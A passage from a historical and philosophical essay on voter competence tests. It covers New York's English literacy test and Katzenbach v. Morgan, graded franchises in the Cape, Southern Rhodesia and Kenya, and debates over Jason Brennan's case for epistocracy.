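Rejall published a set of the tests in 1926. One passage described the work of policemen and ended with the advice not to be afraid of them, "because they are our friends". The last question was why we should not be afraid of policemen. The answer key listed "They are our friends" as right and "They don't hurt us" as wrong.

Examiners had instructions to reject answers that paraphrased, summarised or interpreted the passage, so applicants had to copy the relevant words from it. Like the copying in Mill's entry test, this left examiners little to judge and made marking more consistent.

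The question was not a good measure of reading, even when it was marked consistently. Someone who wrote "They don't hurt us" might have ignored the passage, or understood it and drawn a sensible conclusion. Either way, the answer counted as a failure to read. Someone else could get the mark without knowing what a policeman was, by finding the sentence that matched the question and copying the words after "because". In one sample test the pass mark was six out of seven, so a candidate who lost marks for two reasonable paraphrases would have failed. The pass mark differed from test to test, and according to the official instructions, the key did not cover every possible answer.

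Some applicants did not realise that they had to answer from the passage. William O'Shea, the city's superintendent of schools, recalled an apparently well-educated young woman who failed because she answered the questions without reading the passage. A man who had clearly expected a test of politics wrote Congressman LaGuardia's name ten times. Others had spent hours studying history and civics.

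The educators certainly chose edifying subjects on purpose. One passage said that all Americans speak the name of the Statue of Liberty in reverence, and another praised an Italian immigrant for going to night school because his new country wanted intelligent citizens. Balestri argues that the test was really a lesson in obedience. But people could copy a sentence about the police without believing it, and those most at risk of failing were the ones who took the question as a request for their own opinion.

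### The schools take over

In the autumn of 1922 new voters could choose between the two tests, and few chose the educators' version. In Rochester, where the law affected about 4,000 new voters, only about 100 people took it on the first night. In Brooklyn about half of the roughly 400 applicants failed. The director of the borough's evening schools blamed poor administration of the test, because by then nobody could become a citizen without knowing some English.

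The next year the legislature abolished the inspectors' test and made a certificate from the education authorities the normal proof of literacy. People could instead show that they had finished eighth grade at a school that taught in English, which took twice as many years of schooling as the test was designed for. Election inspectors could still question whether a certificate was genuine or belonged to the person who presented it, and turn away anyone who plainly could not write their own name.

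The legislature had carelessly left references to the old test in two other laws passed on the same day, and New York City's election board argued that the old test was still valid. The state's highest court disagreed that October. Pound (1923), in *People Ex Rel. Chadbourne v. Voorhis*, wrote for the majority that letting each election board run its own test left room for "haste, inequality, favoritism or indifference", which the legislature was entitled to prevent.

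Opponents also argued that the new law demanded more education than the constitution did. Pound replied that literacy meant the ability to read and write English, "nothing more", but he did not decide whether the test stayed within that limit, because no rejected applicant took part in the case. Balestri attributes the opponents' view to the court.

Anyone who failed could retake the test but could not challenge the mark. In 1924 The New York Times quoted an election official on the people who had just failed in the city: "Not one of the 10,000 has any appeal." They would have to study and come back for the next election. A standard answer key reduced the need for appeals, but some need remained because an examiner could misapply the key or the key itself could be wrong.

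### Fifteen minutes and no papers

The 1924 presidential election was the first large trial of the new system. The education department had 2,351 examiners at nearly 2,000 places, but some examiners lacked test papers or certificates. On 1 October two Brooklyn schools turned away about 90 people because the test papers had not arrived. A week later another school ran out of certificates and sent more than 50 people home. One man told a Brooklyn newspaper that he would not come back.

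Applicants had fifteen minutes to finish the test. One evening at a high school in Yonkers, only 46 of 100 passed, and most of those who failed were labourers from the local carpet and sugar factories. Several asked to take the paper home to finish it. The time limit meant that the test measured speed as well as reading ability, although people can read a newspaper at their own pace.

Officials also misapplied the exemptions. Republican leaders complained that inspectors in many districts were refusing women who were exempt from the test because they had been qualified to vote before 1922, even though they had never voted. One inspector refused to register Alice Aimer, a college student with the right diploma, until her mother, a local leader of the League of Women Voters, made him reread the law. H. D. Hausheer, a lawyer who had voted in Ohio, had lost his diploma. He waited an hour and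 a half in a crowded classroom, then left without taking the test or registering.

The rules were at first looser for rural voters. The 1922 law required new voters in cities to prove that they could read, but in places without personal registration, inspectors had to test only people whose literacy they doubted. Village inspectors might well know their neighbours, but the rule also let them pass a friend without a test.

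Balestri treats this as evidence that the law was aimed at immigrants, because illiteracy was supposedly higher in rural New York (10.1 per cent) than in the cities (6 per cent). Both rates are higher than the statewide 5.5 per cent, so they cannot both describe New York. The stronger evidence is that legislators wrote a looser rule for the places where few immigrants lived.

The law of 1923 ended the formal difference, but country people then had their own problems. That October, inspectors wanted certificates by the 20th, but rural districts did not hold the test until the 24th. There were few places to take it, and in most small towns the teachers who gave it were unpaid volunteers.

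### Who failed

These are the results for 1924. The figures for the city and its districts come from O'Shea, and those for the state come from a report by Rejall:

| Place | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| School near Columbia University | 1,364 | 13 | 1.0% |
| Greenwich Village | 633 | 11 | 1.7% |
| An almost entirely Italian district | 592 | 314 | 53.0% |
| All New York City | 44,941 | 10,274 | 22.9% |
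| Rest of the state | 16,203 | 1,982 | 12.2% |
| Whole state | 61,144 | 12,256 | 20.0% |

The figures for the rest of the state are the state totals minus the city's. Balestri gives a failure rate of 9.8 per cent for the rest of the state, but got it by subtracting the city's failures from a figure for passes. The city's failure rate should exclude another 8,345 people who showed diplomas and did not take the test. The published 1924 rate of 16.1 per cent for the whole state seems to include people who showed diplomas.

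Newspapers reported that all 10,274 people who failed in the city were foreign-born, as were about 80 per cent of its applicants. If that proportion held among those who took the test, about 29 per cent of the foreign-born failed and none of the roughly 9,000 native-born people did. It is hard to believe that no native-born person failed under such a strict answer key, but the gap was clearly very large.

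Every district used the same passages and answer key, so most of the difference probably reflects how well people read English. As in Gaston County, unequal schooling could produce unequal results even with fair marking. New York's test was also only in English, so an Italian who read an Italian newspaper every day could fail just as a man who could not read any language would.

O'Shea's own figures do not quite support his claim that the people who failed could not read and write as well as a fourth-grade child. The commission had set a 75 per cent pass standard for fourth-graders, so it had been willing to use passages that a quarter of them failed. About 77 per cent of the city's applicants passed, which would have met that standard.

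The number of failures also does not reliably show how many people the test kept from voting. Some who failed passed later. Many others never tried. Haynes had observed in 1898 that most of the people excluded by literacy tests in general can see that they will fail and stay away. The totals were small compared with the electorate. The 12,256 failures of 1924 equal less than 1 per cent of the 1.5 million votes cast on the amendment three years earlier. This may help explain why Gray and Jenkins found no measurable effect of literacy tests on turnout outside the South.

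### Did the test teach people to read?

Education officials called the test a success and pointed to falling failure rates. The rate was 21.4 per cent in 1923, about 10 per cent in 1928 and between 6 and 8 per cent from 1936 to 1938. From 1923 to 1929, 55,000 of 472,000 applicants failed, which is 11.7 per cent, although Balestri gives the figure as roughly 15 per cent.

A lower failure rate can mean that different people are taking the test. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants fail one year. If a similar group takes the test the next year along with 100 people who read well, the rate halves to 10 per cent, although 20 people still fail. Something like this happened in 1928. Crawford (1931) reports in *Operation of the Literacy Test for Voters in New York* that the presidential contest between Herbert Hoover and Al Smith brought out 163,299 new voters. Bromage explains that officials enforced the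 rules strictly that year, so thousands of literate women without the right diploma had to take the test, and they passed it easily. In other years, he says, about 20 per cent of those tested usually failed, which matches the recalculated figure for 1924.

Crawford gave more credit to evening schools and to stricter English requirements for citizenship. Officials had hoped that the test would fill the evening schools, which more than 80,000 foreign-born adults had attended in the year before it began. Illiteracy in the state also fell faster after the test was introduced, from 5.1 to 3.7 per cent in ten years, compared with 5.5 to 5.1 per cent in the previous ten. But Congress sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1921 and 1924, and many fewer people who could not read arrived as a result. As Balestri acknowledges, this makes it very hard to say how much the test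 contributed.

The test's best-known critic was Benjamin Antin, a Russian immigrant who represented the Bronx and chaired the state senate's education committee. In October 1924 he visited schools where people were taking the test and then wrote to The New York Times. He agreed that the test was "simple and reasonable" and did not blame the education department for enforcing the law, but he objected that English was the wrong thing to test. Many immigrants read about American politics in their own languages, and he cited a Columbia University study that rated the foreign-language press above English newspapers for accurate information about government.

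Antin thought the true test of a citizen was character, which included obeying the law, working hard, supporting a family and taking an interest in the community. Haynes had already answered a similar argument in 1898. He agreed that good citizens might be unable to read, but pointed out that a state cannot examine character as it can examine reading. He also thought that anyone who failed to learn to read despite the many opportunities in America showed a poor idea of citizenship.

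Haynes was right that character is harder to test, but that does not make reading English a good substitute for it. His point about opportunity was weaker for a labourer who worked long hours, and weaker still for immigrant women, who often had little contact with English speakers. Antin's point about newspapers was more damaging, because Antin accepted that voters should be informed and disputed only that they had to be informed in English.

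### Puerto Rican voters and *Katzenbach v. Morgan*

That argument became much harder to dismiss when Puerto Ricans began moving to New York in large numbers after the Second World War. They had been American citizens since 1917, so they did not have to pass the English test for naturalisation. Public schools on the island taught them in Spanish, and New York's literacy test was often the first official requirement that they know English. By 1960 more than 640,000 people of Puerto Rican origin lived in the state. The New York Herald Tribune estimated that the test kept 100,000 to 200,000 of the city's 400,000 Puerto Rican adults from voting.

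José Camacho, a Bronx grocer, had gone to school in Spanish and voted in Puerto Rico. In 1958 he asked a state court to let him take the literacy test in Spanish. He lost there, and lost again in federal court in 1961. He had little chance of winning the federal case because the Supreme Court had upheld North Carolina's English reading test in 1959. The federal judge held that New York had rejected him for his English rather than his race. The judge also said it was reasonable to expect voters to understand the language of the ballot, and called the evidence about Spanish newspapers "immaterial".

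He had more success with the federal Commission on Civil Rights, which concluded in 1959 that New York was denying the vote to substantial numbers of Puerto Ricans. *Status of the Right to Vote* reports that only three of 382 sworn complaints about voting came from outside the South, all from Puerto Ricans in New York.

Each party again took the position that served its interests. In 1961 Robert Wagner, the city's Democratic mayor, proposed offering the test in any language that had a newspaper in the state, which meant at least 27 languages. Most Puerto Ricans voted Democratic, and Republicans in the legislature blocked the change. The Herald Tribune, a Republican paper, defended the test by pointing out that New York had an objective answer key and Southern states did not, but Camacho had never complained about the marking. Joseph Monserrat, who ran the Puerto Rican government's migration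 office, said that some people who could have passed stayed away because they were sure they would fail, and that others could not afford to lose a day's pay.

Congress settled the matter for most of them in the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Under section 4(e), a state could not refuse the vote for lack of English to anyone who had finished sixth grade in an American school, including those in Puerto Rico, that taught mainly in another language. Some registered voters in New York City sued to block the provision, and a lower court ruled for them by two to one. Their lawyer, Avins, argued in *Literacy Tests, the Fourteenth Amendment, and District of Columbia Voting* (1965) that the men who wrote the Fourteenth Amendment never meant to let Congress ban state literacy tests. Several of those men had praised such tests in debate.

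The Supreme Court reversed the decision seven to two in *Katzenbach v. Morgan* (1966). Justice William Brennan wrote that Congress could reasonably think Puerto Ricans needed the vote to get fair treatment from public schools, housing authorities and the police. Congress could also conclude that someone with Spanish newspapers, radio and television could vote as intelligently as someone who read English, and doubt that taking away the vote was a proper way to make people learn a language. The Court thus upheld the law partly on evidence that the judge in Camacho's case had thought irrelevant.

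Justice Harlan, who would write the *Gaston County* opinion three years later, dissented. He thought New York's rule was reasonable because government business and ballots were in English, and a person who read only Spanish had less information on which to base a vote. He also argued that courts, rather than Congress, should decide whether a state had violated the Constitution.

The Court did not rule that New York's test was itself unconstitutional. Until the national ban of 1970, an Italian immigrant who had gone to school in Naples still had to pass it, as did a Puerto Rican who had left school after the fifth grade and could not otherwise prove literacy in English. In September 2024, the New York Board of Regents' *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* still provided for certificates of literacy for anyone who passed the test.

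## Graded franchises in British Africa: the Cape, Southern Rhodesia and Kenya

People who failed New York's literacy test could study and try again the next year. Governments in British Africa made a similar offer on a larger scale. They said that any African who reached a set level of property, income or schooling could vote, and that more people would qualify as the country developed. This offer would mean little if governments raised the standard while people were working towards it.

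The Cape Colony, Southern Rhodesia and Kenya all had a white minority that stood to lose power if many Africans qualified to vote. All three relied heavily on property and income to decide who qualified, and officials treated these as signs of responsibility, much as defenders of plural voting did in Belgium.

### The Cape raises its threshold

The Cape's constitution of 1853 had no colour bar. LSE's *Cecil Rhodes distorted politics in South Africa long before apartheid* (2023) explains that, from 1854, a man of any race could vote at twenty-one if he occupied property of a certain value or earned a minimum salary. The property had to be worth £25, and voters did not have to pass a test of knowledge.

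The colony's parliament left these rules unchanged for 34 years, then tightened them twice within five years. By the 1880s the Cape had expanded east into territories where most people were Black and held land in common. A registration law of 1887 stopped men from counting a share of communal land towards the £25. A farmer with a good house and fields under customary tenure could therefore lose his vote, while a man who owned a £25 cottage kept his. Ancestry24's *Voting South Africa 1853 1970* says the law was meant to restrict African political influence. It also says the threshold rose to £50 in 1887, although other accounts keep it at £25 until 1892.

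Historians have often said that 30,000 Black voters lost the vote in 1887. *Black Disenfranchisement in the Cape Colony, c.1887–1909* (2021) puts the number at about a tenth of that, and finds that more white and Coloured voters lost the vote than expected. (In South Africa, "Coloured" usually refers to people of mixed descent.) The researchers went through the voters' rolls from 1887 to 1909 and sorted the names with a surname-matching formula and manual checks. This is much better evidence than a repeated round number, though the method could misclassify a Black voter with a European surname. The researchers suggest that Black voters resisted attempts to remove them, and that recession and poverty pushed some white voters below the threshold.

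In 1892 Cecil Rhodes, the mining magnate and prime minister, passed an act that raised the property threshold to £75. New voters also had to sign their names and write their addresses and occupations. According to LSE, Rhodes acted because a growing number of Black voters looked likely to influence close elections.

The writing requirement was the first part of the Cape franchise to test a skill, and it was about as easy to judge as the copying in Mill's entry test. The new property threshold did not measure ability. A man who wrote fluently and occupied a £50 house would have passed the year before, but now he failed unless he qualified by his salary.

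In 1908 the Cape Colony had 152,221 electors, of whom 22,784, or 15 per cent, were Black or Coloured. The higher standard set by the 1892 act had therefore not removed Black and Coloured voters altogether. These figures don't show how many people the act kept out, because the colony's territory and population had also grown.

The Cape joined the Union of South Africa in 1910 and kept its own franchise for a time. In 1930 the Union parliament gave the vote to white women but not to other women. Doubling the number of white voters in 1908 would have reduced the Black and Coloured share of the electorate from 15 to 8 per cent without anyone losing a vote. In 1931 parliament abolished the property qualification for white voters only, so the standard that had supposedly ignored race now applied only to people who were not white. In 1936 parliament took Black voters off the common roll and gave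 them separate representatives, so a Black man could no longer qualify for the common roll, whatever his property or schooling.

### A quota for "special" voters in Southern Rhodesia

Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, began with voting rules much like the Cape's. The acting High Commissioner for Southern Africa, a British official, set them in 1898. To vote, men had to write their address and occupation and meet a financial test. *Blowing the Whistle on the Rhodesian Dog Whistle*, a polemical blog series by plagueonbothhouses, gives the alternatives for the financial test as premises worth £75, wages of £50 a year or a mining claim.

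By the mid-1950s the income requirement had risen to £240 a year. Part of the rise only made up for inflation, but few Africans earned close to that amount. Garfield Todd, Southern Rhodesia's prime minister, raised the minimum industrial wage from £4 10s. to £6 10s. a month, or £78 a year. A worker on the new minimum would still have needed about three times his pay to meet the income requirement.

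In 1957 Todd proposed to widen the franchise to people who, in his words, had earned the right to be called "civilized and responsible persons". According to Time's *Southern Rhodesia Who's Civilized*, he wanted to enfranchise Africans who had reached Standard Eight, about ten years of schooling, whatever they earned. The white legislators gave way when he threatened to resign. The resulting rules still required some income from everyone:

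| Class of voter | Income a year | Or property worth | Schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | £720 | £1,500 | No set amount |
| Ordinary | £480 | £1,000 | Primary |
| Ordinary | £300 | £500 | Four years of secondary |
| Special | £240 | | No set amount |
| Special | £120 | | Two years of secondary |

A man with enough money needed no particular schooling to vote, but a graduate who earned less than £120 and owned no property could not vote. This suggests that the scale was not designed to find the best-informed Africans.

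Ordinary and special voters chose between the same candidates, but only the number of special voters was capped. *Time* reported that Todd, to reassure conservatives, agreed that special voters should never exceed 20 per cent of the whole roll. Another account from the period gives the limit as 20 per cent of the number of ordinary voters. With 50,000 ordinary voters, the first limit would allow 12,500 special voters and the second 10,000.

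Under either version, once the roll was full, the next African teacher to apply would be turned away, however well qualified. This contradicts the claim that the vote was open to anyone who reached the standard. Similarly, a driving test would not measure only driving if the examiner stopped issuing licences once a fifth of drivers came from one neighbourhood.

The quota guarded against a small number of new voters. Time expected the change to add about 6,000 African voters, mainly skilled workers such as teachers and medical orderlies, and other estimates ran from 8,000 to 10,000. Even so, members of Todd's cabinet, led by Sir Patrick Fletcher, set out to remove him, mainly because of his racial liberalism. Voters who already qualified could punish a politician for letting others qualify, and Todd's new party won no seats in the June 1958 election.

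### The two rolls of 1961

The British and Southern Rhodesian governments negotiated the next revision with other parties. The National Democratic Party, the main African party, asked for one man, one vote. *61 Constitution*, a partisan pamphlet, says that the other delegates opposed this, and that the party's delegates at first agreed not to oppose the settlement. The party's executive then studied the details and rejected the settlement.

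Britain's draft constitution went to a referendum in July 1961 under the existing franchise, so most Africans had no say in whether the standard that excluded them was acceptable. Only 83,486 people were on the register, and voters approved it by 42,004 to 21,846.

The constitution created an A roll with high qualifications, which dominated 50 constituencies, and a B roll with lower ones, which dominated 15 larger districts. The new system mainly limited how many seats B roll voters could win, in place of a quota on the voters themselves. If the B roll had grown tenfold, its districts would still have elected 15 of the 65 members. Africans could win a majority only by qualifying for the A roll in large numbers.

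In 1962 the electorate voted in the Rhodesian Front, a new party determined to keep white control. In 1965 it won all 50 constituencies, while the mostly African United People's Party won 10 of the 15 districts. That November the government declared independence from Britain, which ended the limited influence Britain had over the next change to the franchise.

### Kenya and the Coutts report

White settlers, Asians and Arabs in Kenya had elected members of the colony's Legislative Council since the 1920s, but the governor still nominated the African members in the early 1950s. Britain was then fighting the Mau Mau revolt, whose supporters were mostly Kikuyu, and wanted to give Africans it considered moderate a larger part in politics. In October 1954 the governor chose Walter Coutts, a colonial official, to recommend how to elect the African members. Hansard (1954) records that the African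 member for each area and two local Africans selected by the provincial commissioner were to help him.

Coutts recommended direct elections with several votes for better-qualified people. The government accepted the principle but drew up its own schedule of qualifications, which the Colony and Protectorate of Kenya's *Sessional Paper No.39 of 1955/1956* (1955) set beside Coutts's version. The main qualifications were:

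| Kind of evidence | What counted |
|---|---|
| Education | Intermediate schooling, with a further qualification for a diploma or degree |
| Income or property | £120 in the past year, or property worth £500 |
| Service | Five years in the army, police or prison service, or seven years' continuous government work |
| Public office | Experience in the legislature, or three years on a local council or African court |
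| Seniority | The status of elder, or an age of 45 |

One qualification was enough for a vote, and people with several could have up to three votes. The schedule included more kinds of experience than Mill's occupations or Belgium's diplomas did, so an old farmer who had never been to school could vote. But it also rewarded service to the colonial state. Hansard's *Africans Electoral Qualifications* gives an official estimate that 82,300 Africans would qualify through army service alone. Five years as a soldier may show that someone is reliable, but it is weak evidence that they understand taxation or land law.

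Kikuyu, Embu and Meru applicants also had to pass a loyalty test, which assessed whether they supported the government rather than whether they could judge it. James Johnson, a Labour MP, said the test had caused "enormous ill-feeling" and could let administrators discriminate (Hansard, 1956). People from these groups also had to pass the test and register before they could join a district political association (Hansard, 1956).

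Johnson was referring to the administrators who kept the registers. Under the rules in the Kenya Gazette (1956), applicants had to appear in person before the district commissioner, the official who governed their district, or one of his assistants. Some criteria left much to these officials' judgment. In February 1956 the Labour MP Barbara Castle asked who would work out the value of the food a family grew for itself, which might bring a farmer up to £120. The colonial secretary had no answer yet (Hansard, 1956). Nine days later Kenya's legislature debated the franchise bill, which it passed without amendment.

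By the end of November, 92,261 people had registered, about 5 per cent of African adults, according to figures in Hansard (1956). The proportion was 7 per cent in North Nyanza but only about 0.5 per cent in Nairobi. The Nairobi figure is odd because the rule rewarded education and cash income, which should both have been more common in the capital. The loyalty test may have kept some people off the Nairobi register, and others may have registered in their home districts. The national total eventually reached 126,000.

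### Did the extra votes change the result?

Kenya's officials counted the ballots of March 1957 separately for people with one, two and three votes, which Belgium's never did. The figures in Hansard's *African Elections* add up as follows:

| Votes each | Voters | Share of voters | Votes | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,697 | 56% | 56,697 | 36% |
| 2 | 32,276 | 32% | 64,552 | 41% |
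| 3 | 12,293 | 12% | 36,879 | 23% |
| Total | 101,266 | | 158,128 | |

The 44 per cent of voters with extra votes cast 64 per cent of the total, so Kenya exceeded Mill's limit by a little more than Belgium had in 1894. Yet the same eight candidates would have won if everyone had cast one vote. The closest race was in North Nyanza, where Masinde Muliro beat W. W. W. Awori by 657 votes. Muliro also had 327 more supporters than Awori, although Awori was slightly ahead among people with a single vote.

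Voters of different grades disagreed most in the Central constituency. Among people with three votes, 1,533 chose Eliud Mathu, who had led the nominated African members, and 792 chose Bernard Mate. People with two votes divided almost evenly. But Mate won the single-vote group by 16,052 to 3,907, which gave him the seat. If only people with more than one vote had taken part, Mathu would have won by 10,867 votes to 8,706.

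The government's scale therefore made little difference among the people it admitted. Its threshold mattered far more, because about 93 per cent of African adults were not on the register. In Central, where most Kikuyu, Embu and Meru lived, the loyalty test may also have affected the result by changing who could register. The separate count cannot show how the people left out would have voted.

### How African politicians responded

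Before the election, British ministers and their critics gave opposite accounts of African opinion. Fenner Brockway, a Labour MP who campaigned against colonial rule, told the Commons that Africans deeply resented the plural votes and the income test. John Hare, the minister answering him, said the reaction had on the whole been "very favourable". Both statements are in Hansard, and neither man gave figures.

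The politicians whom Africans elected quickly rejected the constitution under which they had won their seats and demanded adult suffrage. Willis, Lynch and Cheeseman, in *Voting, Nationhood and Citizenship at the End of Empire in Africa*, describe how they used the officials' own language to make their case, citing the orderly election of 1957 as proof of Africans' "political maturity". Tom Mboya, the trade unionist who won Nairobi, summarised the British position as "You cannot be free because you are not sufficiently educated".

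Earlier in the decade, some Africans had reportedly told Coutts that they had doubts about adult suffrage, but by the early 1960s no African politician in Kenya publicly supported a limited franchise. People who still feared majority rule asked instead for regional government and an upper house.

### Could anyone reach the standard?

Officials defended a limited franchise by arguing that the vote should go to people whose education, achievements or experience enabled them to "make sound use of it". They also believed, as Willis and colleagues explain, that Britain owed its stability to having widened the franchise slowly. This is a serious argument for caution, but it does not explain why the caution applied only to Africans. In Kenya, Europeans and Asians had adult suffrage, as Brockway pointed out in Hansard (1959), so an uneducated settler could vote without passing any of these tests.

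Access to schooling was also very unequal. The best figures are for neighbouring Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, where the government proposed Standard XII, the end of secondary school, as one of the main voting qualifications. In 1956 the territory had 133 African, 262 Asian and 43 European pupils at that level, although Africans were the great majority of the population. Eirene White, the Labour MP who had asked for the numbers, called the standard "ridiculously high" (Hansard, 1956).

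Kenya required less schooling, but children had to pass a competitive examination to continue beyond the lower classes. Ronald Ngala, a teacher who won the Coast seat in 1957, promised to press for abolishing the examination so that every child could study up to Standard 8. He also complained that government departments paid Africans less than Asians or Europeans for the same work. If so, the state was making its own income test harder for Africans to pass, because an African clerk could fall short of £120 while an equally able Asian or European clerk in the same job reached it.

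Unschooled Kenyans could also qualify through seniority or military service, so unequal schooling kept fewer of them off the register than a literacy test would have, though it made a second or third vote harder to get. Southern Rhodesia had no such alternatives, and low wages and scarce secondary schools excluded most Africans before the quota could affect them.

In 1959 the electoral expert William Mackenzie urged that the vote in Kenya be extended rapidly. He argued that people could learn political responsibility only by exercising it, which was close to Mill's reason for giving everyone at least one vote. Officials answered that Africans were not ready. But within months Britain had decided to leave, and it needed elected African leaders who could take over the government with some claim to speak for the country. Officials in London suppressed a statement they had drafted in support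 of the qualified franchise.

For the next election, Kenya used one set of qualifications for all races, listed by Iain Macleod, the colonial secretary (Hansard, 1960). Voters had to be at least twenty-one. They also had to either read and write English, Swahili or their own language, or have an income of £75 or property worth £350. People over forty could vote without meeting either condition. Kenya then adopted adult suffrage for the 1963 election, and more than two million people registered. The register had grown about sixteenfold in six years, far faster than schooling or wages could have improved.

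## What the cases show about competence tests in general

In every competence franchise that became law, people who already held power chose the standard. The franchises differed much more in who applied the standard, who escaped it and what a rejected applicant could do:

| Case | Who chose the criterion | Who applied it | Who was exempt | Who could appeal | Who could change the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
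| Mill's plan (never enacted) | Mill, for Parliament to adopt | Registering officers, and examiners for extra votes | Existing voters, from the entry test | Anyone could sit an examination for extra votes, but not challenge the examiners | Not specified |
| British university seats | The Crown, then Parliament | The universities | From 1918, some women who had passed examinations but had no degree | Nobody, against Parliament's choice of universities | Parliament, and the universities through their degree rules |
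| Belgium | The parties in parliament | Mayors and aldermen | Holders of certain offices, who needed no diploma | Any voter, first to the commune and then to a court | Two-thirds of parliament, or an ordinary majority for local elections |
| American South | Conventions and legislatures run by white Democrats | Local registrars | Mostly white men, and later people already on the rolls | Rejected applicants, but courts seldom helped them | State legislatures, until Congress stepped in |
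| New York | The legislature and the voters, with a test designed by educators | Election inspectors, then teachers | Anyone entitled to vote before 1922, and later people with the right diploma | Nobody could challenge a mark, but anyone could retake the test | The legislature and the education department, until Congress stepped in |
| British Africa | Colonial governments and parliaments | Local officials | Europeans and Asians in Kenya, and white voters in the Cape from 1931 | Unclear | Governments and parliaments that few Africans had elected |

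Belgium's criterion was a bargain in which each party got extra votes for the kind of man it trusted. In Britain, the universities that issued the certificate also set its requirements. Southern conventions started with the people they wanted to exclude and looked for a test those people would fail. New York's educators took care over difficulty and marking, but they tested only English and rewarded repeating the printed answer. The Cape and Southern Rhodesia offered the vote to anyone who reached a standard, then raised the standard or capped the number who could benefit.

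Legislators tended to spare the voters they relied on. Mill's entry test would have exempted people already on the register, as New York's test and the Cape's writing rule did. Southern states did impose new tests on men who already had the vote, but they let many white men avoid them and used them to remove Black men from the rolls. A test that exempts existing voters can only control who joins the electorate. A modern voter exam would presumably apply to everyone, including tens of millions of people who vote now, and these cases offer little experience of an even-handed test on that scale.

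The rules that left officials the least discretion were also the worst measures of political judgement. Anyone can check a degree certificate, a tax receipt or a copied sentence, but none of them shows whether a person understands public affairs. Under the Southern understanding clauses, registrars asked about constitutions and government, which is closer to what voters need to know, but the clauses gave them almost unlimited power. Belgium tried to combine relevant questions with strict procedure in 1883, but its examination still gained a reputation for fraud.

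### The right to a competent electorate

Jason Brennan's case for testing voters in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* starts from criminal juries and does not depend on any past test having gone well. If a jury ignores the evidence, or convicts a man because he is a Muslim, Brennan thinks the man has no duty to accept the verdict and the state has no right to enforce it. He generalises this into a "competence principle" that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, through decisions made incompetently or by incompetent people. Because the principle concerns how people decide, a careless jury wrongs the defendant even if it reaches the right verdict.

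Voters impose their decisions by force on children, foreigners and everyone they outvote. Brennan concludes that these people have a right to a competent electorate, just as a defendant has a right to a competent jury.

Estlund answers arguments of this kind by saying that knowing better does not make someone the boss. A nutritionist may know what you should eat but has no right to make you eat it. Brennan replies that his principle only identifies people who should not have power over others, and gives nobody a right to rule. That is true of the principle, but a voter exam goes further, because removing some voters leaves the rest with all the power.

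Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that any exam would be somewhat unjust, since reasonable people would disagree about where to set the pass mark. He argues that it would be about as unjust as a minimum voting age, while universal suffrage is about as unjust as enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent. His argument relies heavily on the comparison with the voting age, which officials can check from a birth certificate without using their judgment, and which nearly everyone eventually reaches, whatever their race or class. None of the historical tests had both features. Brennan makes the comparison only for a properly administered exam, so the historical cases do not refute him, but they show how hard that condition is to meet.

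He also considers that members of oppressed groups might fail the exam more often, and compares this to requiring surgeons to have medical degrees. If a group's members rarely get to medical school, he argues, society has treated them unjustly, but the requirement is still fair. But voters, unlike surgeons, set school budgets for the people the requirement excludes, so a voter exam can prolong the injustice that its results reflect. After Southern states took the vote from Black men, Black children's schools lost teachers, which made the next generation more likely to fail a reading test.

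Brennan does not deny that governments might abuse an exam, but he replies that people can abuse any political system, so the fair comparison is between an imperfect exam and democracy as it actually works. He cites research finding that voters hold systematically mistaken views about economics and punish politicians for bad weather. The comparison is reasonable, but voters' mistakes justify an exam only if the people who would fail it make worse mistakes than the people who would pass. Some of Brennan's evidence bears on this, such as Scott Althaus's finding that well-informed citizens want systematically different policies from uninformed ones. But he also takes Diana Mutz's research to show that the most politically active citizens are "cartoon ideologues", which points the other way.

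He hopes citizens would watch an exam closely, since they already suspect a plot when officials make honest mistakes counting votes. But in Louisiana, members of the segregationist Citizens' Councils were among the most watchful citizens, and they searched the rolls for Black voters to remove.

Brennan admits that nobody knows how well an exam would work, and suggests trying it first in one relatively uncorrupt American state, such as New Hampshire. New York's test, which lasted almost fifty years, was probably the closest thing to such a trial. Officials counted how many people failed but never measured whether the people who passed chose better governments. A new trial would need to define success in advance.

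### How easily could a government capture an exam?

Many critics think abuse is close to certain. In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* (2025), Gibbons quotes Ilya Somin, who finds it hard to believe that governments would judge voters' knowledge objectively, and Justin Klocksiem, who expects them to use the system against ethnic minorities and other vulnerable people. Gibbons thinks these critics exaggerate. Even if a party had complete control over the questions, its opponents could challenge the exam in court, as people have successfully challenged some American electoral districts drawn along racial lines. They could also work out which facts the exam favoured and teach them to their own supporters.

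Gibbons concedes that both obstacles have limits. Courts may refuse to intervene, as the US Supreme Court did in 2019 in disputes over districts drawn for party advantage. It is also easier for a government to ask about things its supporters already know than for the opposition to teach millions of people something new.

The Southern cases suggest the obstacles are weaker still. The Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's understanding clause 75 years after Mississippi invented such clauses. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington 2012) describes how, as Black Southerners adapted by learning to read, the states made the tests harder by adding tests of character, citizenship and interpretation. Studying helps only if the examiner marks honestly and the standard stays the same. In New York, where examiners had a printed key, someone who failed could study and pass the next year.

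Gibbons argues more broadly that capture threatens many institutions that people accept. A government could use rules against misinformation to silence its critics, or use immigration policy to admit people likely to vote for it. If the mere risk of capture ruled out voter exams, it would rule out these powers too. That much is right, so critics have to show that an exam carries a greater risk. One reason to think it does is that voters can usually remove a government that misuses its other powers, but a government that misuses an exam has chosen which voters get to judge it. This is a difference of degree, because taxes can also drive opponents out of a district, as Gibbons points out.

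The National Interest's *Against Democracy*, on Brennan's book of that name, says that any reasonable epistocracy would keep the usual checks and balances. The Southern states had courts, a written constitution and a federal government above them the whole time they tested voters, but for decades these did little to help Black voters.

Some of Brennan's other proposals have no close counterpart in the historical cases. Under an epistocratic veto, for example, everyone votes for the legislature, but a council of people who have passed a demanding test can strike down laws, though not make them. The test could still be captured, but nobody would lose their vote. In *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem*, Goldstein raises a new objection to this version, based on how moving authority away from the median voter would change political behaviour. The history of voting tests offers little evidence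 on that objection.

### Estlund's demographic objection

Estlund argues that even if a government ran a completely honest exam and the people who passed it did know more, this would not justify giving them more power. He accepts that education, other things being equal, helps people govern wisely. But educated people may also share some feature that harms their judgement more than their education improves it. He calls this the demographic objection.

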